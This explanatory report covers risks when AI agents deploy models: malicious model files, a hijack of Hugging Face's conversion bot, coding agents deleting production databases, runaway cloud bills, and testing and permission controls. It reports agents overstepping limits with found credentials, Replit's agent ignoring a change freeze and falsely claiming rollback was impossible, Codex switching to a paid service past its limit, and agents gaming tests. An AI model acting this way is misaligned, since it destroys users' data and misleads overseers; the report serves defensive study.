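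*Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a set of suspicious models uploaded to Hugging Face, 95% of them built with PyTorch. One tried to open a connection that would have given an outsider control of the machine. Many of the models appeared to come from a South Korean research network, so they may have been security researchers' experiments.

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a safer alternative to pickle that stores weights without executable code. But a safe format doesn't protect against bugs in the program that reads it. GGUF isn't based on pickle either, yet The Hacker News (2026) reports a flaw that let a specially made GGUF file run commands through SGLang. The Bleeding Llama vulnerability was also in the code Ollama uses to load GGUF files.

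### The conversion service

Hugging Face set up an automatic service to convert existing models to safetensors. After a user entered the name of a repository, a bot had to open the unsafe PyTorch file to convert it, and then proposed the result to the owner as a pull request.

Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) had already identified this risk. It found that the conversion script loaded pickle files without restriction, and recommended turning the restriction on or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation, and the auditors marked the issue as resolved.

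That fix depended on a person reading the warning, but the online service ran the same loading code automatically. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could run code inside the service. The service stored the bot's access token, and an attacker who stole it could have used the bot's trusted name to propose altered models to any repository. In a replica of the service, HiddenLayer also made its code persist after a page refresh, which suggested that an attacker could tamper with later users' conversions.

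HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, says it didn't take the token. It asked whether someone might already have compromised the service, but presented no evidence of this. A compromise could have had a wide reach, because the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Microsoft and Google had accepted its changes in some of the site's most downloaded repositories.

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give the company time to shut down the service or add safeguards. A file listing from Hugging Face shows the service still running about three years after its launch, with a script that an employee had updated about two months earlier. The listing doesn't show whether the script now restricts what a pickle file can do.

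A user or agent that asks for the safer safetensors format could also load a converted file that the model's owner never accepted and nobody reviewed. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated* describes a change to its Transformers library that applies when a program asks for safetensors and the repository has none. The library looks for an open pull request with a converted file, or asks a conversion service to make one, and then uses that file.

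Agents face the same problem with warnings as the conversion service did. The script's command-line version lets the user skip the confirmation by adding `-y`. An agent that adds `-y` to keep a job moving removes the only protection the 2023 fix provided.

A model repository can contain malicious instructions even when its weights are harmless. HiddenLayer also found malware in a trending Hugging Face repository with more than 200,000 downloads in a day. HiddenLayer reports that the repository's README matched that of a legitimate project except for one instruction, which told users to run a loader script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched and ran hidden commands, and it suppressed errors. An agent that followed the README would have run the script too. Opening unfamiliar models in a disposable container, without stored credentials or access to the internal network,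 would limit what such a script could reach.

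## Incident reports of agents changing live systems

Agents have damaged live systems with no attacker involved, whereas most of the security faults in the previous section do harm only when an attacker finds them. The best-documented cases involve databases and general cloud infrastructure, but an agent that deploys a model often has the same kinds of credentials and runs the same kinds of commands.

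### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies and hosts it with the cloud provider Railway. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway. It looked for a credential that would allow this and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single delete command, which Railway's system ran without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the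 live production database that customers depended on, along with its backups.

The newest backup Crane could still find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane and Railway, the two parties with direct knowledge, agree that the agent used a Railway API token saved on disk. Smith (2026), however, writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that it used an AWS key.

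Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much Railway is to blame. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available, though he admits that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens cover fewer projects or environments, but only a separate login method for outside apps restricts individual actions. A token limited to the production project might therefore still have let the agent delete the volume.

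Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab says Railway later restored all of it and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS got its data back. But The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained. That matches the gap left by Crane's first, partial restoration, so the article may have combined two stages of the recovery.

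Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had violated its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it's weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. One of the rules the agent quoted was about destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and didn't literally cover storage volumes. The delete command, which both Crane and Railway published, is much better evidence.

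### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent to build an app. At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, which Lemkin didn't know. According to SaaStr, the agent saw empty results from the database and then ran destructive commands, despite repeated instructions to freeze all changes. It deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

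The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried Replit's rollback anyway and it worked. The false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's report if he had known what he learned later.

Accounts differ on how much was at stake. SaaStr describes the data as live business records. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin later clarified that the data was real but the app was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. Replit didn't contest the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "unacceptable", according to The Stack, and the company began separating development databases from production ones.

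### Terraform with an old state file

On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev wanted to move a small website to AWS with Claude Code. He already used Terraform to manage the infrastructure of the course platform DataTalks.Club. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real resources it manages. Its `destroy` command deletes whatever is on that list. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so the same commands had very different effects over the course of an hour:

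| State file in use | What it listed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None, on the new computer | Nothing | Terraform started building a second copy of everything |
| New file from that attempt | The duplicates | `destroy` would have removed only the duplicates |
| Old file from the old computer | The whole course platform | `destroy` removed the course platform |

Grigorev stopped the first attempt when he noticed the long list of new resources, and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets. Grigorev didn't notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the new state file with the old one. The agent then said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. He thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

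The command removed the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. To get faster help, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) blames for the loss, only created duplicates by itself. The deletion happened because the agent loaded an accurate description of production at the wrong moment. Grigorev writes, "This incident was my fault."

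### The outage at Amazon

The fourth case has no first-hand account from the people who ran the agent. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that shows customers their cloud costs, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

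Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. In that reply, Amazon did not say what Kiro did or how long the interruption lasted.

Despite their different tones, both accounts include an engineer with broader permissions than intended, and Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The permissions explain how a deletion was possible, but not why Kiro would choose one when a person with the same role might not have. Amazon wrote an internal review but hasn't published the details that would answer that question.

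Amazon also disputes the report of a second incident. It told the newspaper that the incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote in its public reply that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only internal systems.

### Causes the cases share

| Cause | PocketOS | Replit | Terraform | Amazon |
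|---|---|---|---|---|
| More permission than the task needed | Yes, a token for the whole account | Yes, access to live data during development | Yes, control of an unrelated platform | Yes, by both accounts |
| Production credentials within reach | Yes, in an unrelated file | Yes, built into the service | Yes, in the shared setup | Yes, through the engineer's role |
| Same account could delete backups | Yes, the ones the user could see | No, rollback worked | Yes, the ones the user could see | Not reported |
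| No effective confirmation step | Yes | Yes, only written instructions | Yes, the user let the command run | Yes, no second approval |
| Mistaken belief about the environment | Probably, by the agent's own explanation | Yes, the user thought the databases were separate | Yes, the user expected only duplicates to go | Not reported |

Excess permission appears in every column, so it is the most obvious thing to fix. But asking for approval isn't enough on its own. In the Terraform case, Grigorev saw the agent's proposal and would probably have approved it, because it didn't list what the command would delete.

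In the three cases with deleted databases, the data was recovered from a copy that the user couldn't see or that the agent had said was unusable. None of the users had planned to recover it that way. Someone with the same setup on a provider without hidden backups could have lost the data permanently.

### Runaway cloud bills and the missing GPU cases

The best-documented runaway bill also came from ordinary cloud servers. In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full AWS access and asked it to index DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practice internet routing. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent set up five machines with 48 processor cores each, plus other services, and then repeatedly reapplied its template, duplicating the whole setup. The operator found out about a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which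 AWS later reduced to $1,894. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a DN42 member's account, has sections on "gaslighting" the agent and wasting its AWS traffic. Some members seem to have tried to increase its costs, so the agent wasn't solely responsible for what happened. The title is an exaggeration, since a $1,894 bill doesn't establish that anyone went bankrupt.

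Agents can also spend money on other models. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reports that OpenAI's Codex reached the limit of a flat-rate plan and wrote a program that used a pay-per-use service instead, which cost $453 in one day. The user's list of prohibitions didn't mention that service.

No well-documented public case involves an agent running up a large GPU bill or destroying a model-serving system. Two incidents are similar. A three-person agency was charged $14,000 in one day for Claude requests on AWS, but InfoQ attributes the charge to attackers with stolen keys. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student describes an £11,550 Google Cloud bill for training a model. No agent was involved, and Google later cut the bill to £2,887.72.

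The student had set a budget alert, but it didn't stop the job, and the warning email arrived hours after the student had found the charge. AWS's cost data can also lag by up to 24 hours. In that time, five machines with eight H100s each would cost about $5,700 at the AWS price given earlier, even without the duplication in the DN42 case. AWS logs the creation of new machines within minutes, so an alert on that log could reach the operator much sooner.

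The lack of GPU cases doesn't show that agents handle GPUs safely, because organizations may keep the bills from such incidents private. Deleting an endpoint also tends to be less dramatic than deleting a database, because the operator can usually download the weights again and restart the service. An organization that trained its own model and kept only one copy of the weights can't do this.

### Counting incidents

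Cyera, the security company that disclosed the Ollama flaw, published a count of such cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026). Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group them, and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm in a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

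Cyera sells data-security products, including some of the kinds the article recommends, so it has a reason to present the problem as large. The numbers are also inconsistent. The three main categories add up to 218, perhaps because the article counts some cases twice, and it gives 65 deletions in the text but 69 in a chart. Some of its examples are unlike an agent changing a server, such as robotaxis that stranded passengers and a chatbot whose customer records were in a publicly accessible database.

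Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting agents act unattended. That is plausible, but the count could also have risen because people used agents more or reported failures more often. If agents did four times as many tasks and people reported twice the share of failures, the number of reports would increase eightfold with no change in the risk per task.

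The count of 188 failures doesn't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks went well. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if agents had completed a million tasks on production systems, or one in 5.3 million if they had completed a billion. The count also doesn't show whether agents are more dangerous than engineers, who delete databases by mistake too.

Other collections report different figures, partly because they include different kinds of cases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) covers roughly 546 incidents, of which 31.1% involved data loss and 48 caused financial loss, in some cases because agents set up expensive cloud infrastructure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 cases of agents damaging or leaking files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss, but the collection mixes accidents with exploits. *The Agent Incident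 Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, separates the two. It lists the Replit deletion as actual harm and an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstration, because no customer had documented damage.

Incident collections can also preserve errors from early reports. The AI Incident Database dates the PocketOS deletion correctly and notes that Railway helped recover the data. But one report stored under that entry, Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives the wrong date and still says PocketOS is working from its three-month-old backup. Accounts of newer incidents may also change. In October 2026, Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV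 show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. Without a detailed account from the people involved, these reports aren't enough to identify the cause.

Controlled tests do have a known number of runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test with 6,560 runs, 66.22% of which completed the task while also showing a predefined sign of unsafe behavior, but warns that this isn't a production incident rate. Researchers have also started recreating real incidents, as in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). Repeating one setup many times could show how often an agent makes the same mistake in that setup, which a single incident can't show.

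Incident reports best cover failures that people notice quickly, such as a missing database. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection almost certainly undercounts failures that leave no trace, which include some of the most serious deployed-model failures described in earlier sections. For example, a quantized model that has stopped refusing harmful requests still answers every call, so its operator may never notice the failure.

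## Evidence on testing a deployment before and after release

Silent failures rarely reach an incident report, so someone has to look for them. The agent's own account is weak evidence, which is why DeployBench relied on a hidden test. An operator can do the same by running a series of checks whose expected results don't come from the agent.

### What each check catches and misses

Two of these checks involve live traffic. A canary release sends a small share of real requests to the new version before sending it the rest, and a rollback returns the service to the previous version.

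| Check | A failure it catches | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request-and-response tests | The endpoint rejects a valid request or omits a field | Wrong answers in the right format |
| Comparison with reference outputs | The serving code swaps an image's color channels | Errors on inputs unlike the test inputs |
| Task accuracy of the converted model | Quantization ruins many of the answers | New mistakes that corrected ones cancel out |
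| Safety tests of the converted model | The model stops refusing harmful requests | Failures in a language the tests don't cover |
| Proof that the intended processor is active | The model runs on the CPU instead of the NPU | A busy NPU that calculates wrong answers |
| Load test | Many long requests exhaust the server's memory | Problems that only a different mix of requests triggers |
| Canary release | Real traffic crashes the new version | Rare faults, and wrong answers that nobody checks |
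| Monitoring | Response times rise as usage changes | A decline in quality that looks like normal variation |
| Rollback rehearsal | The previous version no longer starts | Harm that callers suffer before a rollback |

Gretz and colleagues start with the tests that use the fewest resources, to catch simple errors before any resource-intensive run. Their scripted requests cover chat, streaming, tool calls and structured output, and include malformed requests, which should get a clear error message. The operator has to test every API that callers use because, in the researchers' experience, a mismatch in the code that reads a model's tool calls can damage answers through one API without affecting another.

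When comparing outputs with a reference, the operator should check the final decisions and the largest numerical difference, because cosine similarity can be perfect even when a decision changes. An available NPU can sit idle, as one did in the Qualcomm tests, so the operator can watch a hardware monitor and measure speed while requests run to confirm that the intended processor is active.

### Replaying recorded sessions

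In a November 2026 study, Gretz and colleagues followed four large mixture-of-experts models (GLM-5.3, Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3) through the five stages outlined in the first section, from small-scale testing to production. They ran the models on H100 and H200 GPUs with llm-d, an open-source system that distributes requests among many copies of a model. They built much of the testing software themselves and didn't compare their process with a simpler one.

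The team chose its first settings in small-scale tests that replayed public traces (recordings of other people's requests) at eight rising levels of simultaneous use, restarting the server each time to clear the cache. To capture a more relevant workload, it then had real agents attempt programming, hardware-design and terminal tasks on the deployed models, and recorded every request in full. The team used these tasks in place of customers' work because recording the full content of production traffic generally requires users' consent.

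For sizing, the team replayed these recordings instead of running the agents again. An agent given the same task twice may take a different path each time, so two servers tested with live agents could face very different loads. The replay program works out which earlier requests each request depended on and sends it only after those have finished. It inserts the model's new replies into later requests but reuses the recorded tool results, and where possible it makes the model call the same tool as in the recording.

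Gretz and colleagues tested this method on 40 recorded sessions from each of two benchmarks. They replayed the sessions and also ran the same tasks again live. The table shows the 95th-percentile load as a multiple of the recorded load, so 95% of sessions were at or below each figure. Ranges cover the two benchmarks.

| Load | Replay | Live rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | Up to 1.18 times | Up to 4.98 times |
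| Longest single input | Up to 1.30 times | Up to 1.85 times |
| Total output tokens | 1.28 to 2.04 times | 3.84 to 4.52 times |

If a recorded session had 100,000 input tokens, a replay would usually stay below 118,000, while a live rerun could reach nearly 500,000. Someone who compared two server settings with live agents might therefore prefer the one that happened to get easier sessions. Replay is less exact for output than for input. On one measure, its median load was 0.74 times the recording's, so a replay can also make a server look more capable than it is.

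Other programs control the output more tightly. *AgentReplay* (2026) makes the model produce exactly the recorded tokens, rather than just the same number of them, because the text determines how much of the cache the server can reuse and which experts the model activates. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes a program that can fix either the number of output tokens or the tokens themselves. Gretz and colleagues decided against forcing tokens because it requires changes inside each inference engine. Forcing tokens also can't reveal wrong answers, because the recorded tokens replace whatever the model would have produced.

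### How the workload changes a hardware estimate

When tested on the recorded sessions, all four models handled about half as many simultaneous sessions before performance declined as they did on the public traces, and throughput per GPU was about 60% as high. Gretz and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the lengths of the answers and the shape of the sessions, which depend on the model that produced them.

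If public traces suggest that one eight-GPU server can handle 40 sessions at once, an operator who has to serve 400 would estimate 10 servers. If each server can handle only 20 real sessions, the operator needs 20 servers. If the target is tokens per second instead, and each server delivers 60% of the estimated rate, the operator needs 17 (10 / 0.6 = 16.7). Ten extra servers would cost about $349,000 a month at the AWS price given earlier.

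These ratios aren't a general correction factor, because an organization whose sessions are lighter than the public traces might need fewer GPUs than it planned. After release, the team compared request lengths in its recordings and the public trace with those of about 2.2 million requests that GLM-5.3 had received over four days. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. For input length, the distance was 0.135 to 0.161 for the four recorded workloads and 0.223 for the public trace. No single recording matched real use, which is a reason to record several kinds of task.

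The recorded sessions also exposed a fault that more hardware wouldn't have fixed. All sessions from one benchmark began with the same long text. The router gives priority to servers that have already cached a request's opening text, so it sent most of the traffic to a few servers and left the others almost idle. The team fixed this by giving the router exact token counts instead of estimates. The public traces couldn't have triggered the fault, because their replayed sessions shared no opening text.

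Varying the tests was more useful than running them longer. The researchers recorded which statements of vLLM's Python code ran while the server handled requests. Their 24 test runs ran 9,778 statements in total, and a single smoke-test request ran 5,748 of them (59%). Program-generated workloads ran 8,581 statements in the first two minutes but only 214 more in the next four hours. None of the 24 runs triggered the code that moves cached data from ordinary memory back to the GPU, so they designed another workload to trigger it.

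However, running a line of code doesn't show that it works correctly. The study also leaves security and safety out of scope, so a deployment could pass all five stages with an open port or a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests.

### The arithmetic of a canary release

Some faults appear only with real traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements for a canary: a way to deploy the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good, and a release process that uses the result.

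Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new version, which answers 1 in 1,000 requests wrongly. The canary handles 1,000 requests a day, so the operator can expect one wrong answer a day. The chance of seeing none is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

The fault therefore has a 37% chance of not appearing on the first day and a 5% chance of not appearing in the first three days. Sending 10% of requests to the new version would reduce the first-day chance to less than 0.01%, but callers would get about ten wrong answers that day. A full release would produce about 100 a day.

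This calculation assumes that faults occur independently and that someone recognizes each wrong answer. If people check only 5% of the canary's answers, they have a 95% chance of missing the fault on the first day.

The old version may also make mistakes. If it answers 1 in 2,000 requests wrongly, one wrong answer from the canary is weak evidence that the new version is worse. If the new version answers 1 in 1,000 wrongly, the operator would have to check about 47,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 1,000 answers per version a day, that would take 47 days. Running stored requests with known answers before release can provide the same number of comparisons without exposing any callers to the new version's mistakes.

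### How often release checks miss faults

Companies that describe their canary tests publish more about false alarms than about missed faults. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that every code and configuration change at the company must pass, including changes to machine-learning services. The checks often compare updated machines with machines still running the old version, so that a daily peak in traffic isn't mistaken for a fault. When a check fails, most systems roll back the change automatically.

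Over a year, Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Engineers can now test a new rule on 30 days of past data before using it. The paper gives no miss rate, but it reports that the smallest canaries provide too little data for some checks and that some faults become visible only after hours of traffic.

Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that canaries at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. The company tracks how often canaries miss faults but doesn't publish the rate. A canary can miss an accidentally deleted endpoint because the new version produces no measurements for it. A change in data format can make the canary look healthier than the old version, since only the canary can read the new data. CloudKitchens now also monitors whole business processes, which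 can reveal both problems.

*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Incidents can have causes other than a release, so the remaining three-quarters don't measure how often canaries miss a faulty release.

These accounts mostly concern ordinary software, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary releases of models have received little formal study. If quantization silently made a model's answers worse, the model would still pass a canary release that measures only crashes, error rates and delays.

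Monitoring after release can also miss faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but the company found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Sending the live endpoint a fixed set of test inputs every day might reveal such a decline sooner, but it could still miss an intermittent fault.

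### Language models that judge a release

*Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tests a language model that reads measurements, logs and change requests to flag bad changes. Its F1 scores on three sets of 33 to 364 cases ranged from 0.925 to 1.000, compared with averages of about 0.87 to 0.89 for older methods. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of bad changes caught. The paper doesn't report missed changes and false alarms separately, so a score of 0.925 could mean that the model missed anywhere from 0% to 14% of bad changes.

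In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), an automatic gate for language-model applications approved 36 of 38 test runs and flagged two for rollback. No approved version triggered a rollback in later runs. But the same gate evaluated those later runs, so a fault it can't detect would not have counted as a miss.

*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look for configuration drift, where a system's live settings no longer match the intended ones. When some tools returned false information, a standard agent got 27.3% of the tasks right. A pair of agents that cross-checked results from different tools got 50.0% right, a large improvement but still far too low for them to approve releases on their own.

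Gretz and colleagues use the language model more narrowly. An ordinary program calculates the figures for a test run, Claude Code interprets them, and a validator rejects the report if any figure has changed. This prevents the model from making up better figures, but it can still misinterpret the real ones.

### When a rollback fails

A canary release limits damage only if the operator can return to the old version. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) points out that a crash during a canary can leave the new version active if the deployment program reports the failure without first rolling back. The rollback can also crash. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) tested four kinds of error inside the rollback routine, 50 times each. The new version stayed live, but the log recorded both the original error and the failed rollback, so an operator would know to step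 in.

To roll back a model, the operator needs the old converted file, the matching engine and settings, and hardware that can run the file, which may be hard to rent again during a shortage. Keeping the old version running until the canary ends avoids this problem, but the operator has to pay for both versions. A rollback can't undo what callers have already done based on wrong answers, such as blocking a customer's payment.

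### Who should write the tests

An operator could ask the agent that built the service to write the tests too. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small software services and tests for them. They then ran these tests on reference versions of the services, each containing one of 46 planted faults. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average.

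A separate instance of the same model caught 95.4%, which reduced the miss rate from 14.9% to 4.6%. It started without the builder's conversation, wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code, and added more after reading it. Typically, the builder had handled a subtle case correctly but hadn't tested it, so the builder's tests wouldn't have caught a later change that broke that handling.

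Using another company's model, GPT-5.5, in the same role didn't help. It caught 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this job.

The separate tests used about 67,000 to 126,000 tokens per service in each run, at most about an eighth of what MADE used per successful deployment. False alarms may be a bigger drawback than token use. All the builder's programs were correct, yet the tests that had caught the most faults blocked 14 of 15. Most of these blocks came from a bug in the researchers' test program, but the tests would still have blocked 8 after a fix. Excluding tests that the reference version also failed reduced the number blocked to 2. With no faulty programs from the builder, the study couldn't measure how many the tests would have stopped.

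Other experiments found tests to be much less reliable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a specification alone. Depending on the model, a correct human-written program passed 30% to 56% of the test suites, and the suites caught 13% to 84% of incorrect programs. In *FeatureArc* (2026), an agent's own test result barely predicted whether its work would pass the hidden tests. The work passed them 52.9% of the time when the agent's final test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed.

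In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that judge other agents' work. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. Most of the false rejections analyzed came from programs that rejected every solution they received. In some cases, the agent had submitted its program without checking that it accepted any correct solution.

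Separately written tests can still be very good. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent wrote up to 50 test inputs for each of 41 programming-contest problems. Its tests had a coverage of 0.952, compared with 0.809 for the next-best method.

The builder's access to the tests also affects what it builds. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an agent asked to write a software library. When it could run the tests, it put the tested behavior into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Without the tests, it left the library incomplete. Sion and April gave the builder an example of each failure but not the test code. An operator could likewise show the deployment agent a failed request and the rule it broke while keeping the other tests hidden.

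Tests written by people need checking too. Yin and colleagues had to discard 35 tasks from an established benchmark because it counted skipped tests as passed. Deployment tests are easier to check because the original model can serve as a known correct version. Before relying on a test of the model's answers, the operator can run it on the original model, which should pass, and on a deliberately damaged copy, such as one with swapped color channels, which should fail. The original model can't provide expected results for access control, so the operator also has to send requests that the server should refuse, such as one without a key.

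## Permissions, approval, records and legal duties

An organization can limit what an agent does while building a deployment by restricting the agent's permissions and requiring approval for its changes. Tests can show whether the deployment works, but they don't limit the agent's actions. The evidence for permission limits and approval requirements comes mostly from incidents they would probably have prevented, not from controlled trials.

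### Permissions and spending limits

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that deploys a model has to read the model files, create a server and read its logs. It rarely needs to delete a database or change another service's firewall.

Credentials should also expire. AWS, for instance, can issue temporary credentials that last an hour by default. The PocketOS agent could not have used an expired token, but its deletion took only seconds, and expiry gives no protection while a credential is valid. Credentials therefore also have to exclude destructive actions.

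Separate accounts for testing and production protect against an agent that mistakes one for the other. If the agent's credentials cover only the test account, the cloud provider will refuse its command to delete a production disk. Separate accounts can cost a little more, which is why Grigorev had combined his two projects.

Backups need protection from the agent too. AWS can lock a backup until a set date, so that even an administrator can't delete it earlier. An organization that trained its own model should lock a copy of the original weights, but it will have to pay for the storage until the lock expires.

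A quota limits how many machines an account can run and, unlike a budget alert, takes effect immediately. With a quota of one eight-H100 machine, an agent could spend at most about $1,146 a day on those GPUs at the AWS price given earlier. The quota would also prevent the service from adding machines when real demand rises. A limit on one service doesn't cover others. When the Codex user's subscription ran out, the agent switched to a service that charged by use.

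### One GPU request, from plan to server

An agent with permission to rent GPUs can still rent the wrong ones. Organizations can reduce this risk by separating planning from execution. The agent writes a plan, a program checks it against fixed rules, a person approves it, and another process carries it out.

Suppose a team asks an agent to deploy the 70-billion-parameter model from the hardware section. The service must handle ten 32,768-token requests at once, and the budget is $10,000 a month. The agent can look up prices and write files, but it can't create servers. It writes a Terraform configuration, and Terraform uses it to produce a plan listing every resource Terraform would create, change or delete.

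A policy checker, such as the open-source program Open Policy Agent, then applies two rules to the plan. No firewall rule may admit traffic from the whole internet, and the cost must stay within the budget:

GPUs × hourly price × 730 hours ≤ $10,000

The table shows four plans the agent might submit, at the median price of $3.39 per GPU-hour:

| Plan | Monthly cost | Long requests at once | Result |
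|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GPUs, private network | $59,400 | 120 | The budget rule stops it |
| 4 GPUs, open to the internet | $9,900 | 13 | The network rule stops it |
| 2 GPUs, private network | $4,950 | 0 | Passes both rules, but can't do the job |
| 4 GPUs, private network | $9,900 | 13 | Passes both rules and goes to a person |

The 24-GPU plan comes from counting the wrong attention heads. The checker doesn't check the head count, but it rejects the plan because it costs too much. It accepts the two-GPU plan, which is cheap and private but too small. A reviewer would notice the shortfall only if the required capacity appeared next to the estimated capacity. The team could also add the capacity requirement to the checker as a third rule.

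After approval, a separate process applies the saved plan with credentials the agent cannot access. That process has to confirm that the plan is the one the person approved, because the agent could have changed it since then. Terraform adds some protection because it rejects a saved plan if the recorded state of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made.

The budget rule has to calculate cost from the maximum number of copies, because the four-GPU plan could cost $29,700 a month if it lets the service grow to three copies. A rule should also fail any plan with values it can't read, such as the logging settings that the scanner Trivy couldn't resolve. The agent must not be able to edit the rules, since one InferenceBench agent relaxed a check in its copy of the test program.

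An automatic rule also works when the person is wrong. A rule against deleting databases would have stopped the command that Grigorev agreed to.

### How reliably people review changes

There is little direct evidence on how often people catch faults in infrastructure changes written by agents. Older research on code review suggests they miss many. In a 2013 experiment led by Anne Edmundson, 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced developers didn't necessarily do better. These reviewers knew they were looking for security flaws, so someone approving an agent's plan between other tasks might well do worse.

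The earlier cases suggest that what a reviewer examines matters. The people who found the faulty SLO-Guard test program and the idle Qualcomm processor had examined the work itself or a measurement of it, whereas Grigorev had only the agent's account. An approval request should therefore show what the plan would delete, its maximum cost and who could reach the service, and a program should extract these facts directly from the plan.

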